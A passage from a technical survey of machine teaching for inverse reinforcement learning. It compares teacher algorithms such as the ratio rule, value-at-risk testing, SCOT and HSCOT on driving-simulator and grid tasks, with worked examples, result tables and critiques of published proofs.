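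Kamalaruban and colleagues define richness as a condition on the learner's actual step, which is the features shown minus the features expected. The 2021 version leaves out the subtraction, so it restricts the features of the demonstration itself. On the two roads, the target lies in the negative direction for both weights. The clear road has features (0, 0), and the only other drives have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), which point away from the target. No demonstration satisfies the 2021 condition, even though this learner learns quickly under the rule. The same would happen in any task where the features record things to avoid.

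Another condition in the appendix limits the learner's step sizes. Combined with the proof's other bounds, it seems to hold only if the learner starts within ε/2 of the target, and such a learner needs almost no teaching. This too is a calculation from the published conditions, and a different proof might not need them. For now, the logarithmic rate is better supported for the omniscient teacher than for the ratio rule.

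A slower guarantee follows from the inequality above and needs no richness condition. Suppose that the reward is linear, transitions are deterministic, and episodes are finite and undiscounted. Suppose also that the teacher can show any drive its soft policy might produce. If r_t is the ratio of the chosen demonstration, η the step size and D the greatest possible length of d, each lesson reduces the squared distance to the target by at least

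2η · log r_t − η² · D²

The squared distance can't fall below zero, so the ratios can't stay large forever. With a step size of ε/D², the largest available ratio must drop to e^ε or less within

‖λ_1 − λ*‖² · D² / ε²

lessons. At that point, no drive is more than about 1 + ε times as likely under the teacher's policy as under the learner's. From every start, the value gap is then at most about ε times the difference in reward between the best and the worst possible drive. The number of lessons grows as 1/ε², much faster than log(1/ε), but the teacher can check the condition for stopping itself, by looking at the ratios.

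The argument fits the behavioural-cloning learner even better. If its action scores are weighted sums of features, the logarithm of the ratio again equals the progress towards the target minus a divergence, this time summed over the states the demonstration visits. This learner doesn't plan ahead, so nothing has to cancel between one state and the next, and the result also holds when transitions are random. However, the divergence is even less constant, since it differs between two demonstrations from the same start.

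The guarantee requires small steps because the ratio rule, like the blackbox rule, does not account for step length. With a step size of 1, nine lessons on the two roads bring the learner to within 0.29 of the target, with a value gap of about 0.01. The learner now avoids grass slightly more often than the teacher does. A drive over the grass from A has the largest ratio (1.14), so the teacher shows it next. This moves the grass weight in the right direction but much too far, from −1.17 to −0.41, and the value gap jumps to 0.09. The teacher could have avoided this jump by stopping when all the ratios were close to 1.

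### The driving experiments

Yengera and colleagues tested the rule in the driving simulator built by Kamalaruban and colleagues, using a maximum-entropy learner and a behavioural-cloning learner, and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared it with the omniscient, blackbox and random teachers, with two versions of the rule that each use only one score, and with a batch teaching set.

The ratio rule performed about as well as the blackbox teacher, although the rule had no access to the true reward. This is plausible because the teacher computes its policy from the reward, so the policy retains much of the same information. With the ratio rule, a teacher can also use a policy from another source, and a taxi driver's recorded trips could in principle supply one. But the rule needs the probability of each action, which a driver can't report any more easily than a reward function, so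 someone would have to estimate it from many trips on similar roads.

The ratio rule did better than the omniscient teacher when the learner's reward was non-linear. This needs explaining, because the omniscient teacher has complete information about the learner and can calculate the result of every lesson.

### When there is more than one good target

The omniscient teacher steers the learner towards a single set of weights. This makes sense for a linear reward because the learner's fitting problem is convex, so descent from any starting point leads to the same minimum.

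A non-linear reward can have several separate minima. The non-linear learner of Kamalaruban and colleagues can solve the task with the restricted lane and the police by using weights of 1 and −3 in the squared part of its reward. Flipping both signs doesn't change the square, so weights of −1 and 3 give the same rewards. A learner with those weights would drive perfectly, even though its weights would be far from the omniscient teacher's target.

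A smaller example shows how this can mislead the teacher. Suppose a driver chooses between a restricted lane and a clear road worth 0. The learner represents the value of the restricted lane as u², with a single weight u. The target is u = 1, and the teacher follows the corresponding soft policy, so it takes the restricted lane 73% of the time. The learner starts at u = −0.5 and takes it 56% of the time. With a step size of 1, the teacher's two possible demonstrations have these effects:

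| Demonstration | New weight u | Distance from u = 1 | Learner's chance of taking the restricted lane | Ratio before the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted lane | −0.94 | 1.94 | 71% | 1.30 |
| Clear road | 0.06 | 0.94 | 50% | 0.61 |

The ratio rule picks the restricted lane, and one lesson almost completes the teaching. The omniscient teacher picks the clear road because that cuts the distance to its target from 1.5 to 0.94. It then has to erase the learner's existing preference and rebuild it with u of the opposite sign. The learner also moves slowly near u = 0, where u² is almost flat. The omniscient teacher needs four more lessons to bring the learner's chance of taking the restricted lane back to 70%.

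The example is extreme, and an omniscient teacher could avoid this mistake by aiming for the closer of the two targets. But swapping two hidden units in a neural network leaves its output unchanged, so a large network has an enormous number of equivalent weight vectors, and finding the closest one is impractical. Comparing behaviour avoids the problem because equivalent weights produce the same policy and therefore the same ratio.

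The lemma gives no guarantee for the ratio rule in this setting, and the rule can also fail when the learner cannot represent the teacher's behaviour. The example in which the blackbox teacher got stuck shows how. In the version with four starts, the restricted lane earns 3 at C and loses 3 at D, but a linear learner has to take it equally often at both. A teacher that follows the soft policy of the true reward makes the right choice 95% of the time at each. The learner makes the right choice at most 50% of the time at one of them, so one of the two ratios is always at least 1.9. The ratios at A and B start lower, at 1.46 and 1.76, so the teacher goes back and forth between C and D forever, as the blackbox teacher did, and never teaches the learner about grass or pedestrians.

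### A learner that orders its own data

Many learners have demonstrations but no teacher to choose among them. Yengera and colleagues adapt the rule to this case by letting the learner order its own training data. The learner can still calculate how difficult each demonstration is for its current policy, but it replaces the teacher's score with a task-specific measure of difficulty chosen by someone who knows the problem.

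Experiments tested this with behavioural-cloning learners that navigated a grid, either to find a shortest path or to solve a version of the travelling-salesman problem, in which the agent has to visit several places by a short route. Over five runs, a learner that used only its own score did about as well as one that also used the task-specific score, though five runs may be too few to detect a small difference.

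One likely reason is that the teacher's score is most useful for screening out bad demonstrations. On the two roads, it stops the teacher from showing a collision merely because the learner doesn't expect one. If the training data contain only good solutions, there is nothing to screen out, so the ratio behaves much like the learner's score. The result might not carry over to data with errors. A learner that picks the demonstrations it finds least likely would keep choosing a recorded wrong turn, because it would keep failing to predict that turn.

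Choosing demonstrations this way also takes computing time. The learner has to run its current policy on every candidate before ranking them, so a method that halves the number of updates could still take longer overall. Ranking a small random sample each time, instead of the whole set, could limit the extra work.

### Long demonstrations and small errors

The difficulty score multiplies the probabilities of all the actions in a demonstration, so it is sensitive to length. Suppose a perfect teacher can choose between two demonstrations. In the first, the learner would take each of 20 actions correctly 90% of the time. In the second, only one decision matters, and the learner gets it right 20% of the time. The ratio is 8.2 for the long demonstration and 5 for the short one, so the rule selects the long one, even though the learner has nearly mastered that skill. This isn't a problem in the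 driving simulator, where every road has the same length, but routes on a grid can vary greatly in length.

Errors in the learner's estimated policy multiply in the same way. If the teacher underestimates the learner's probability of the correct action by a tenth at each of ten steps, its ratio for that drive is too high by a factor of 2.9. An estimate based on simple counts can be even worse. A learner that takes the clear road half the time has about a 3% chance of never taking it in five test drives, and the teacher would then calculate an infinite ratio. Yengera and colleagues avoid these problems by giving the teacher the learner's exact policy in every round.

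## Teaching when the learner shows little of its behaviour

The blackbox teacher of Kamalaruban and colleagues requested 200 test drives from the learner for every five lessons, or 40 for each drive by the teacher. A simulated learner can produce these drives in moments, but a human pupil would spend nearly the whole course taking tests.

### Probing less often

Yengera and colleagues tested how much their ratio rule depends on close observation of the learner. The rule picks demonstrations that are far more probable under the teacher's policy than under the learner's. Every B rounds, the teacher queries the learner k times in every state, not only the start states, and estimates the probability of each action as the share of queries in which the learner chose it. The teacher uses this estimate until it queries the learner again. In the driving simulator, even one query per state means 800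 queries each time.

With a maximum-entropy learner, the rule remained competitive with a teacher that sees the exact policy in every round. When the teacher probed only every 40 rounds, but with unlimited queries, the learner did slightly better at some points late in training than it did with the fully informed teacher. The researchers suggest this is possible because the greedy choice is not necessarily the best in the long run, so a teacher loses little by departing from it.

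With unlimited queries, the teacher has exact but outdated information about the learner. The result at B = 40 therefore shows that the rule can work with outdated information, but does not test it with noisy information. A teacher that sees only a few drives has to deal with both.

### One drive per round

Zayanov and colleagues (preprint 2023, conference paper 2024) let the teacher watch the learner drive only once per round. The teacher picks the start state, uses the drive to update its estimate of the learner's policy, and then gives a demonstration, which may start from a different state. The teacher and learner both know the reward features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The teacher does not know how the learner updates its weights.

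The teacher chooses the start state using value-at-risk, a measure of how large a loss could plausibly be. At level α, it is the smallest number z for which the loss is at most z with probability at least α. The teacher draws 5,000 sets of weights that the learner might have and uses the drives it has seen to judge how plausible each set is. For each start state and set of weights, it calculates how much worse its estimate of the learner's policy would do than the learner's real policy if those weights were correct. It then tests the learner from the start state where the value-at-risk of this loss, at the 95% level, is largest. The method comes from active IRL, but here the teacher makes the queries instead of the learner.

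On the two roads, suppose the teacher estimates that the learner picks either option half the time from both starts. Suppose also that every grass weight between −1 and 0 is equally plausible, as is every pedestrian weight between −10 and 0. At the 95% level, the teacher uses weights of −0.95 for grass and −9.5 for a pedestrian. A maximum-entropy learner with the first weight would still take the grass 28% of the time, so taking it 50% of the time lowers expected reward by 0.95 × (0.50 − 0.28), or about 0.2. A learner with the second weight would almost never hit the pedestrian, so hitting the pedestrian 50% of the time lowers expected reward by about 9.5 × 0.50, or 4.75. The teacher therefore tests the learner at B.

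After the test, the teacher runs IRL on the learner. It starts from its previous estimate of the learner's weights and takes 100 gradient steps towards weights that make the new drive more probable. Features that don't affect the drive keep their old weights, so the teacher retains some of what it learned in earlier rounds. This gives the teacher an estimated policy for every road, including roads where it has never seen the learner drive. The teacher then applies the ratio rule to a pool of ten trajectories per road and shows the learner the one with the highest ratio.

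### A learner that keeps changing

Standard IRL assumes that all the observed drives come from one policy, but a learner's policy changes after every lesson. If the teacher treats all the drives as a single sample, it estimates an average of the learner's past policies.

Zayanov and colleagues deal with this in two ways. The policy estimate uses only the newest drive as evidence. For choosing the next test, the teacher keeps the older drives but gives them less weight. If ξ_1, …, ξ_k are the learner's drives so far, the plausibility of weights λ is proportional to

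P(ξ_k | λ) · P(ξ_{k−1} | λ)^c · P(ξ_{k−2} | λ)^(c²) · …

with c = 0.4 in the experiments. The newest drive counts fully, the one before it counts 0.4, and the one before that 0.16.

Suppose the teacher has watched ten drives from A on the two roads, and the learner took the grass in the first five and the clear road in the last five. If the teacher weights all ten drives equally, its best estimate of the chance that the learner takes the grass is 50%. With the discount, the estimate is 1%, which is much closer to how the learner drives now.

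The discount also throws away good evidence. The weights of all the drives add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 drives. On the two roads, a lesson at B doesn't change how the learner drives from A, so an old drive from A would still be valid evidence after any number of lessons at B. The formula discounts it anyway. Zayanov and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest discounting only drives that a later lesson could have made obsolete.

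Relying on the newest drive to estimate the policy has a similar drawback, which the researchers call a risk of overfitting. Suppose a learner on the two roads is indifferent at both starts, and the teacher drives perfectly and has a correct initial estimate. The teacher watches one drive from A. If the learner takes the clear road, 100 gradient steps with a step size of 1 lower the estimated chance of grass to 1%. The ratio for a lesson at A is then about 1.01, compared with 2 at B, so the teacher gives its lesson at B. If the learner takes the grass, the estimate rises to 99% and the ratio at A is about 100, so the teacher gives its lesson at A. The teacher's choice therefore depends entirely on a 50/50 choice by the learner. A drive in the simulator involves ten decisions instead of one, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers suggest including older drives in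 the estimate at a lower weight, or watching more than one drive per round.

### The experiment

Zayanov and colleagues tested their teacher in the driving simulator, with a version of the reward in which the restricted lane earns 1 and police make no difference. The learner started with random weights between −10 and 10. Over 16 runs, the researchers compared five teachers and recorded how many rounds each needed, on average, to bring the value gap down to a given level:

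| Teacher | Gap of 2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations, no tests | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Tests at random starts, then the ratio rule | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Standard value-at-risk and IRL, then the ratio rule | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| The proposed teacher | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Exact knowledge of the learner's policy, then the ratio rule | 5 | 11 | 27 |

The proposed teacher needed about half as many rounds as random teaching and about 1.7 times as many as the teacher that knew the learner's exact policy.

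The teacher that used the standard methods did well for the first six rounds, when it had few old drives to distort its estimate of the learner. Its performance then deteriorated, and it took longer than random teaching to reach all three levels, so relying on an outdated estimate can be worse than having none. This teacher differed from the proposed one in how it chose tests and how it estimated the policy, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. However, the teacher that tested the learner at random starts used the improved estimation method and beat random teaching at every level, which suggests that the estimation method accounts for much of the difference.

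Choosing the tests carefully helped mainly at the beginning. To reach a gap of 2, the teacher with random tests needed 13 rounds and the proposed teacher needed 8. To reach a gap of 0.5, they needed 49 and 46. Early on, the teacher has almost no information about the learner, so a well-chosen test helps a lot. Later, most of the advantage over random teaching seems to come from having any recent estimate of the learner and applying the ratio rule to it.

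The table counts rounds, and every teacher that tests the learner uses two drives per round, one by the teacher and one by the learner. The proposed teacher therefore needed 92 drives to reach a gap of 0.5, while the random teacher needed 96. For a gap of 1 the totals are 38 and 36, and for a gap of 2 they are both 16. If a test drive takes as much effort as a demonstration, the proposed teacher saves almost none. It is worth using when demonstrations are harder to arrange than tests, for example when an expert surgeon has to give them but a trainee can practise on a simulator at any time. Test drives might also benefit human pupils directly, since they learn from practice, unlike the learner in this experiment.

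### What the results depend on

The conference paper uses the behavioural-cloning learner, which has no reward function. This is an odd choice for a paper on teaching inverse reinforcement learners, and it contradicts the paper's assumption that the learner acts on a reward. But it makes the test harder, because the teacher interprets every drive as if a maximum-entropy planner had produced it. The teacher still succeeds, which suggests that its model of the learner only has to be roughly right.

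Zayanov's master's thesis of December 2022, an earlier version of the conference paper, used a maximum-entropy learner with the same step size and range of starting weights. Its teacher reached any gap above 1 in almost as few rounds as a teacher that knew the policy exactly. The larger shortfall in the conference paper may therefore result from a wrong model of the learner.

The thesis also tested a much simpler way of choosing the test: the teacher asks the learner to drive from wherever the last demonstration began. The reasoning is that a demonstration mainly changes the weights of the features it contains, so the teacher should look for changes there. This rule requires no calculation, and its average value gap was lower than that of value-at-risk throughout the 20 rounds, though the difference was not statistically significant in any round. The simple rule's results differed significantly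 from those of a teacher with exact knowledge of the policy in one round out of 20, about as often as chance would produce at the thesis's 5% significance level. Those of value-at-risk differed significantly in 12 rounds. The conference paper leaves out the simple rule.

The simple rule can fail if the teacher begins by assuming that the learner already has the right weights. The teacher may find a mistake at the first starting point it tests, give a lesson there, test the same place again and never discover the learner's other mistakes. The thesis avoids this by having the teacher first assume that the learner's weights are the exact opposite of the right ones. The teacher then has a reason to give lessons everywhere, and it tests the learner in the same places.

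Value-at-risk measures the loss using the rewards that the learner might have, rather than the true reward. A teacher using it could therefore use tests to find out what weight the learner gives police cars, which do not affect the true reward. In the thesis, the teacher with value-at-risk mostly tested the learner on roads with stones, roads with grass and pedestrians, and roads with a restricted lane. The right-hand side of these roads consists largely of one feature, so an error in a single weight counts at many steps, which may explain why the teacher chose them.

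The absolute values of the candidate weights also always add up to 24, roughly the same as for the true reward weights, while those of the learner's eight starting weights add up to 40 on average. Since larger weights make a maximum-entropy learner more consistent, most candidates describe a less consistent driver than the teacher is likely to meet.

When the teacher knew the learner's initial weights, as if from an entrance exam, value-at-risk differed significantly from exact knowledge in 2 of the 20 rounds instead of 12. The teacher still had to follow the learner's progress from one drive per round.

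### Knowing when to stop

The teacher's algorithm stops when the learner's value gap falls below the tolerance, but it calculates this gap from the learner's true policy, which the teacher can't see. In an experiment, the researchers can access that policy and stop at the right moment. A real teacher would have to estimate the gap from very few drives.

More tests could settle the matter, but the teacher would need many of them. To be 95% confident that a learner hits a pedestrian on fewer than one drive in twenty, a teacher needs to see 59 drives in a row without a collision. The proposed teacher observed only 46 drives in the whole course that led to a gap of 0.5. The learner also has to stay the same throughout the tests, so the teacher can't combine them with lessons.

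Zayanov and colleagues leave the convergence proof to future work, but part of it is easy to supply. Suppose the teacher's estimate of the log ratio is off by at most b for every demonstration. The demonstration with the highest estimated ratio then has a true log ratio at most 2b below the best available. The ratio rule moves the learner towards the target as long as the true log ratio is clearly positive, given a linear reward, deterministic transitions and small learning steps. The teacher therefore keeps making progress until the best available log ratio falls to about 2b.

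A proof still needs a bound on b. After a single drive on the two roads, the teacher estimated the learner's chance of taking the grass at 1% or 99%, when the true chance was 50%. The logarithm of one ratio at A is therefore off by 3.9, while the true logarithm for the clear road is only 0.7. A proof would have to show that such errors become rare or cancel out over many rounds, even though the learner changes after each round.

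### The learner's reward or its policy

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. This is a serious problem for a learner inferring the teacher's reward, but it matters less for a teacher observing a learner, because the ratio rule uses only the probabilities of the learner's actions. If two rewards lead to the same policy, the teacher would choose the same demonstration under either.

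The teacher estimates a reward so that it can generalise. One drive passes through ten of the simulator's 800 cells, so a teacher that only counted actions would have no information about the other 790. The reward's eight weights apply to every cell, so if the learner steers around grass on one road, the teacher can infer that it will probably do so on other roads with grass. The ambiguity is a problem when two rewards agree on the drives the teacher has seen but differ on roads it hasn't, and a well-chosen test can show which is closer to the truth.

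The teacher could make the same connection without a reward by fitting a behavioural-cloning model to the learner's drives, one that scores each action by the features of the next cell. This would give the teacher a policy for every road without any planning, and it would have been the correct model for the learner in the conference paper. Zayanov and colleagues did not try it. A reward has the advantage when the learner plans ahead, because the teacher can then use it to predict what the learner will do when the immediate features look the same but the consequences differ.

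### No feedback at all

Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the feedback altogether. They compare the teacher to the author of a mathematics textbook, who must order the material without knowing the reader. The set of demonstrations is fixed, and the teacher chooses only the order in which a maximum-entropy learner receives them.

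The starting point is the omniscient teacher's rule. Its useful term depends on the demonstration through ⟨λ* − λ_t, μ(ξ)⟩, the demonstration's reward under the target weights minus its reward under the learner's. A teacher that can't see λ_t is left with ⟨λ*, μ(ξ)⟩, so it shows the demonstrations with the highest reward first. Dropping the unknown term amounts to assuming that the learner's weights are zero, which is a sensible guess for a beginner but becomes less accurate as teaching continues.

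A second version orders demonstrations by their probability under the soft policy of the target weights instead of by total reward. Total reward favours demonstrations that start close to the goal, whereas a demonstration's probability depends on how its reward compares with what is achievable from the same start. The two versions performed about equally well in the experiments.

The researchers also designed a way to order the demonstrations for a learner that has no teacher. This self-paced learner uses only the demonstrations that its current policy makes fairly probable, and it gradually relaxes the threshold until it includes the rest.

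They tested these methods on three grids of 20 by 20 cells, with 100 demonstrations each, and on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods, with 81 demonstrations. They repeated each test about 200 times with different starting weights. The error is the distance between the teacher's and the learner's feature expectations, in hundredths, after as many demonstrations as the set contains:

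| Task | Random order | Highest reward first | Whole set at every step | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Grid 2 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Grid 3 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Towers of Hanoi | 5.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

(The last column is for the learner that relaxes its threshold most slowly.)

On the grids, a good order roughly halved the error without any information about the learner. The gain was smaller for error in expected reward, which is closer to the value gap. On the third grid, showing the highest reward first reduced this error from 3.7 to 3.0, about a fifth.

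The learner's step sizes probably explain part of the effect. The step for the t-th demonstration is 1/t, so the first demonstration has 100 times the weight of the hundredth, and the first ten account for more than half of the total. Placing a demonstration early therefore also gives it more weight. This would explain why showing the highest-reward demonstrations first protected the learner against bad ones. When 30% of the teacher's actions were random, the error rose to 8.9 in random order but only to 2.5 in this order, since the worst drives came at the end, when each demonstration changed the learner little. It would also fit Troussard and colleagues' finding that their methods gave no advantage when the learner used an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts its own step sizes.

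Yengera and colleagues also tested a teacher that ranks demonstrations only by how probable they are under its own policy, and it did worse than the full ratio rule. This is compatible with the finding of Troussard and colleagues, who remove each demonstration from the pool after use, so their teacher can't show the same easy drive in every round.

The self-paced learner is harder to reconcile with the ratio rule, because it starts with demonstrations it finds easy, while the rule favours those the learner finds hard. However, the experiments used different baselines. The self-paced learner was compared with one that averaged the whole set at every step, not with one that studied the hardest demonstrations first. Starting with easy demonstrations may also keep the learner from moving far in a poor direction when early steps are very large.

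The researchers then tried the reward-based order on a real robot arm, a Franka Emika Panda, which had to carry a ball on a spoon past an obstacle and drop it into a cup. A person guided the arm by hand through 33 demonstrations. To apply the learner, the researchers grouped the arm's possible positions, each described by seven joint angles, into 40 states and gave each state its own reward weight. Showing the highest-reward demonstrations first again beat random order, but by less than in most of the simulations. The researchers suggest that the 40 states may be too crude a model and that a person demonstrates by intuition instead of maximising a reward. Giving each state a separate weight may also matter, because a demonstration then teaches the learner only about states that the demonstration or the learner's own policy would visit, so an early lesson contributes less to later ones.

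On the grids, the order led the learner to find out where to go before it had seen any obstacles or dangerous areas, because the demonstrations with the highest reward began close to the goal. This would matter on a real machine. Troussard and colleagues propose that future courses teach obstacles as early as possible, giving up some speed so that a half-trained robot already knows what to avoid.

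## Fixing the demonstrations in advance, and when watching the learner helps

Troussard and colleagues took a set of demonstrations as given and chose only their order. In older research on batch teaching, the teacher chooses the set but not the order.

### What a demonstrated action rules out

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, start from what a learner can infer from a single action of a perfect driver. If the driver takes action a in state s, then a must be at least as good there as any alternative b. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, this means

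w · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) ) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) is the discounted feature total that the driver can expect after taking a in s and driving perfectly from then on. Each inequality keeps the weights on one side of a flat boundary through zero, known as a half-space, and rules out the rest.

The clear road from A shows that the grass weight is at most zero, and the clear road from B shows the same for the pedestrian weight. We can add a third start, E, where the driver has to choose between grass and a pedestrian. A perfect driver takes the grass, so the grass weight must be at least as high as the pedestrian weight.

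Cakmak and Lopes measure the learner's uncertainty by the volume of weights that satisfy all the inequalities so far. They estimate this volume by drawing random weights from a box and counting the ones that fit. Their teacher keeps adding the demonstration that shrinks the volume most. If both weights can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a lesson at A leaves half of the possible weights. A second lesson at B would leave a quarter, and one at E would leave an eighth, so the teacher picks E.

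They also state that the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value of their measure. But they define the measure as a negative volume, so the inequality as printed implies that the greedy set leaves less uncertainty than the best set. The theorem they rely on applies to the volume removed, so a greedy set removes at least 63% as much volume as the best set of the same size.

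In tests on two small maps, this teacher chose starts from which two routes were almost equally good. For example, when one kind of terrain carried a larger penalty than another, a single demonstration began where the long way round was only just worthwhile, so the learner could infer how large the penalty was. An IRL learner given demonstrations from random starts needed about 16 times as many to do similarly well on the first map's tasks, and about 8 times as many on the second's. The blackbox teacher would give the nearly tied starts a low priority, because taking the worse route from them loses hardly any reward.

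### Covering every constraint

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that a small volume doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The method also fails when two actions are equally good. Suppose a driver with true weights (−1, −2) must choose between crossing two stretches of grass and hitting one pedestrian, each of which costs 2. If the teacher demonstrates both options, the learner concludes that the pedestrian weight is twice the grass weight. The weights that fit form a line, which has no area, so the teacher stops. But the line includes (1, 2), and a learner with those weights would try to hit pedestrians.

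Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works with the constraints directly:

1. Compute the perfect policy and the inequalities that describe every reward for which this policy is optimal.
2. Remove the inequalities that follow from others.
3. Generate candidate demonstrations from each start state and note which of the remaining inequalities each one reveals.
4. Keep picking the demonstration that reveals the most new inequalities until none are left.

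With starts A, B and E, the constraint from B follows from the other two, so SCOT teaches only A and E. Any of the three lessons would halve the possible weights if taught first, so the volume method might teach B first and then need all three.

Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action, and the learner inferred the most likely reward from the whole set.

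| Method | Actions shown | Value gap | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.54 | 31% | 9 minutes |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.08 | 20% | 27 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.56 | 19% | 2.9 hours |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The volume method stopped too early, even with ten million samples. SCOT showed at least twice as many actions and taught the task almost perfectly.

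Two of Brown and Niekum's theoretical claims about SCOT need qualifying. They call it a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest teaching set, but this factor applies to the number of constraints that greedy selection covers with a fixed number of demonstrations. To cover all n constraints, greedy selection can need up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times as many demonstrations as the smallest set, or 3.6 times as many for 20 constraints. They also claim that any non-constant reward that satisfies all the constraints leads to perfect behaviour. Weights of (0, −1) satisfy all the constraints from A, B and E, yet a learner with these weights is indifferent to driving over grass. A learner that maximises likelihood avoids such borderline weights, because indifference makes the teacher's choices less probable.

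### The same set for a learner that takes single steps

The theory behind SCOT covers learners that use Bayesian IRL, maximum-likelihood IRL or policy matching. All three fit a reward to the complete set of demonstrations, so their order makes no difference, and repeating a demonstration adds no new constraint.

Suppose the single-step learner starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 1 and receives SCOT's two demonstrations. The clear road from A moves its weights to (−0.5, 0). At E it then expects to hit the pedestrian 62% of the time, so the drive over the grass raises the grass weight by 0.62 and lowers the pedestrian weight by the same amount. The learner ends at (0.12, −0.62) and slightly prefers grass to a clear road. If the demonstration from E comes first, the learner ends at (−0.12, −0.50), where both weights have the right sign.

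Repetition helps too. If the teacher keeps alternating A and E, starting with A, the grass weight is negative after the third pass. With a step size of 0.1, the original two lessons would barely change the learner, which would still hit the pedestrian from B 49% of the time. SCOT doesn't specify the order, the number of repetitions or the step size. Zayanov and colleagues make the same point about order, which they say might be crucial for a learner that can't process the whole set at once.

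### Several environments and other kinds of feedback

The July 2026 paper *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, by Larian, Lin, Wu and Brown, extends SCOT in two ways. First, besides giving demonstrations, a teacher can say which of two drives is better, correct a drive, or stop one halfway. If the teacher never makes a mistake, each of these kinds of feedback gives the learner inequalities of the same form as before.

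With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most, because each one compares the chosen action with every alternative along the route. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow it down more than demonstrations do, because they can also rank two bad drives. The proof assumes that the demonstrations don't already imply all such rankings. A learner that stays in the same environment doesn't need this extra information, because it only needs to know the best drive. The information could help in a different environment, where the best available drive might resemble one of the bad ones.

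The second direction is the number of environments. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment offers choices that the first one lacks. For example, a driver who always starts from A never faces a choice involving a pedestrian, so the learner could end up with any weight on pedestrians.

Their algorithm, HSCOT, first picks a few environments that together reveal all the constraints, then picks feedback within them. They tested it on 50 small grids and 50 layouts of a maze with lava, keeping ten of each for the final test. The learner again fitted its reward to all the feedback together. HSCOT left no value gap on the unseen grids and almost none on the unseen mazes, while the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen environments left a clear gap on both. When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, HSCOT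 used an average of 4.3 grids and 5.5 mazes, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random choice. Random choice was the only baseline, so we can't tell from this experiment how HSCOT would compare with an interactive teacher.

### SCOT against the ratio rule

In Yengera and colleagues' driving experiments, the ratio rule consistently taught the maximum-entropy learner faster than either SCOT or random demonstrations did. Their text doesn't compare SCOT with random demonstrations, but Zayanov and colleagues read the results as showing that SCOT did no better than random, so they left batch methods out of their own experiment.

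This is weak evidence against choosing demonstrations in advance, because the test didn't use the kind of learner that SCOT was designed for. The learner took one gradient step per demonstration instead of fitting its reward to the whole set. It saw SCOT's set once, in whatever order the algorithm produced it, and then saw random demonstrations. After the first few demonstrations, the SCOT teacher therefore differed from a random teacher only in what its learner had already seen.

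The reward was also a poor match, because SCOT assumes a weighted sum of features, and Yengera and colleagues note that no such sum captures the best behaviour in this version of the simulator. The only linear rewards that satisfy all of SCOT's constraints therefore leave the learner indifferent between a right action and a wrong one in at least one state.

A fairer test would let the learner keep all its demonstrations and refit its reward after each one. The ratio rule might still win, for instance by skipping lessons on what the learner already knew. Its lead would then come from the teacher's knowledge of the learner, whereas in the 2021 experiment some of it may have come from SCOT having no plan for the order or repetition of demonstrations.

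### Sequencing and observing

An interactive teacher can adapt the sequence of lessons to how the learner updates, and it can observe the learner. A teacher can have the first advantage without the second, though people often treat them as one.

The maximum-entropy learner's update involves no chance, so an omniscient teacher can simulate the whole course and plan every lesson in advance. The sequence B, B, A, B for the two roads came from such a simulation. The teacher would learn nothing new by watching a real learner make the same updates.

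The same is true of behaviour that looks like a response to the learner. Yengera and colleagues found that, with a learner that already knew T0 to T3, the ratio rule returned to the crowded lanes of T1 when the learner's driving there got worse. Their teacher detected the decline by observing the learner, but a teacher with a correct simulation would have predicted it.

Observing the learner helps when the teacher's simulation of it could be wrong. Suppose the omniscient teacher plans ten lessons on the two roads, eight of them at B, for a learner it assumes starts at (0, 0). The real learner starts at (0, −2), so it already has the right pedestrian weight. The planned lessons take it to (−0.88, −2.71), which is 0.72 from the target of (−1, −2). A teacher that observed the learner first would give two lessons at A and stop, leaving it 0.12 from the target.

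With a linear reward, a wrong guess about the learner's starting weights can do only limited harm. The learner's update is a gradient step on a convex function, the soft value of the start state minus the demonstration's reward under the learner's weights. If the steps are small enough, two learners that receive the same demonstration never move further apart. After a planned course, the real learner's distance from the target is therefore at most the simulated learner's distance plus the teacher's initial error. In the example this bound is 0.13 + 2, and the real distance is much smaller.

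In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) prove a comparable result outside IRL, for a learner whose initial knowledge is a probability distribution. If the teacher's estimate of this distribution is slightly off, the learner's final error is at most ε(1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁) instead of ε, where δ₁ and δ₂ bound the error in the teacher's estimate. With both at 0.2, the learner's final error is at most 1.5ε.

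If the learner's starting point is the only thing the teacher doesn't know, the teacher needs to observe the learner only once. *Know Thy Student* (2022) takes this approach in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner works from a fixed collection of data. The teacher first finds out which parts of the environment the student has already explored, then builds a set of demonstrations that leaves them out. Observing the learner again after every lesson makes sense when the teacher doesn't know the update rule or when chance affects what the learner takes in. For example, if a learner ignored half its lessons at random, even a perfect initial assessment would soon be out of date.

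### Learners that keep every consistent hypothesis

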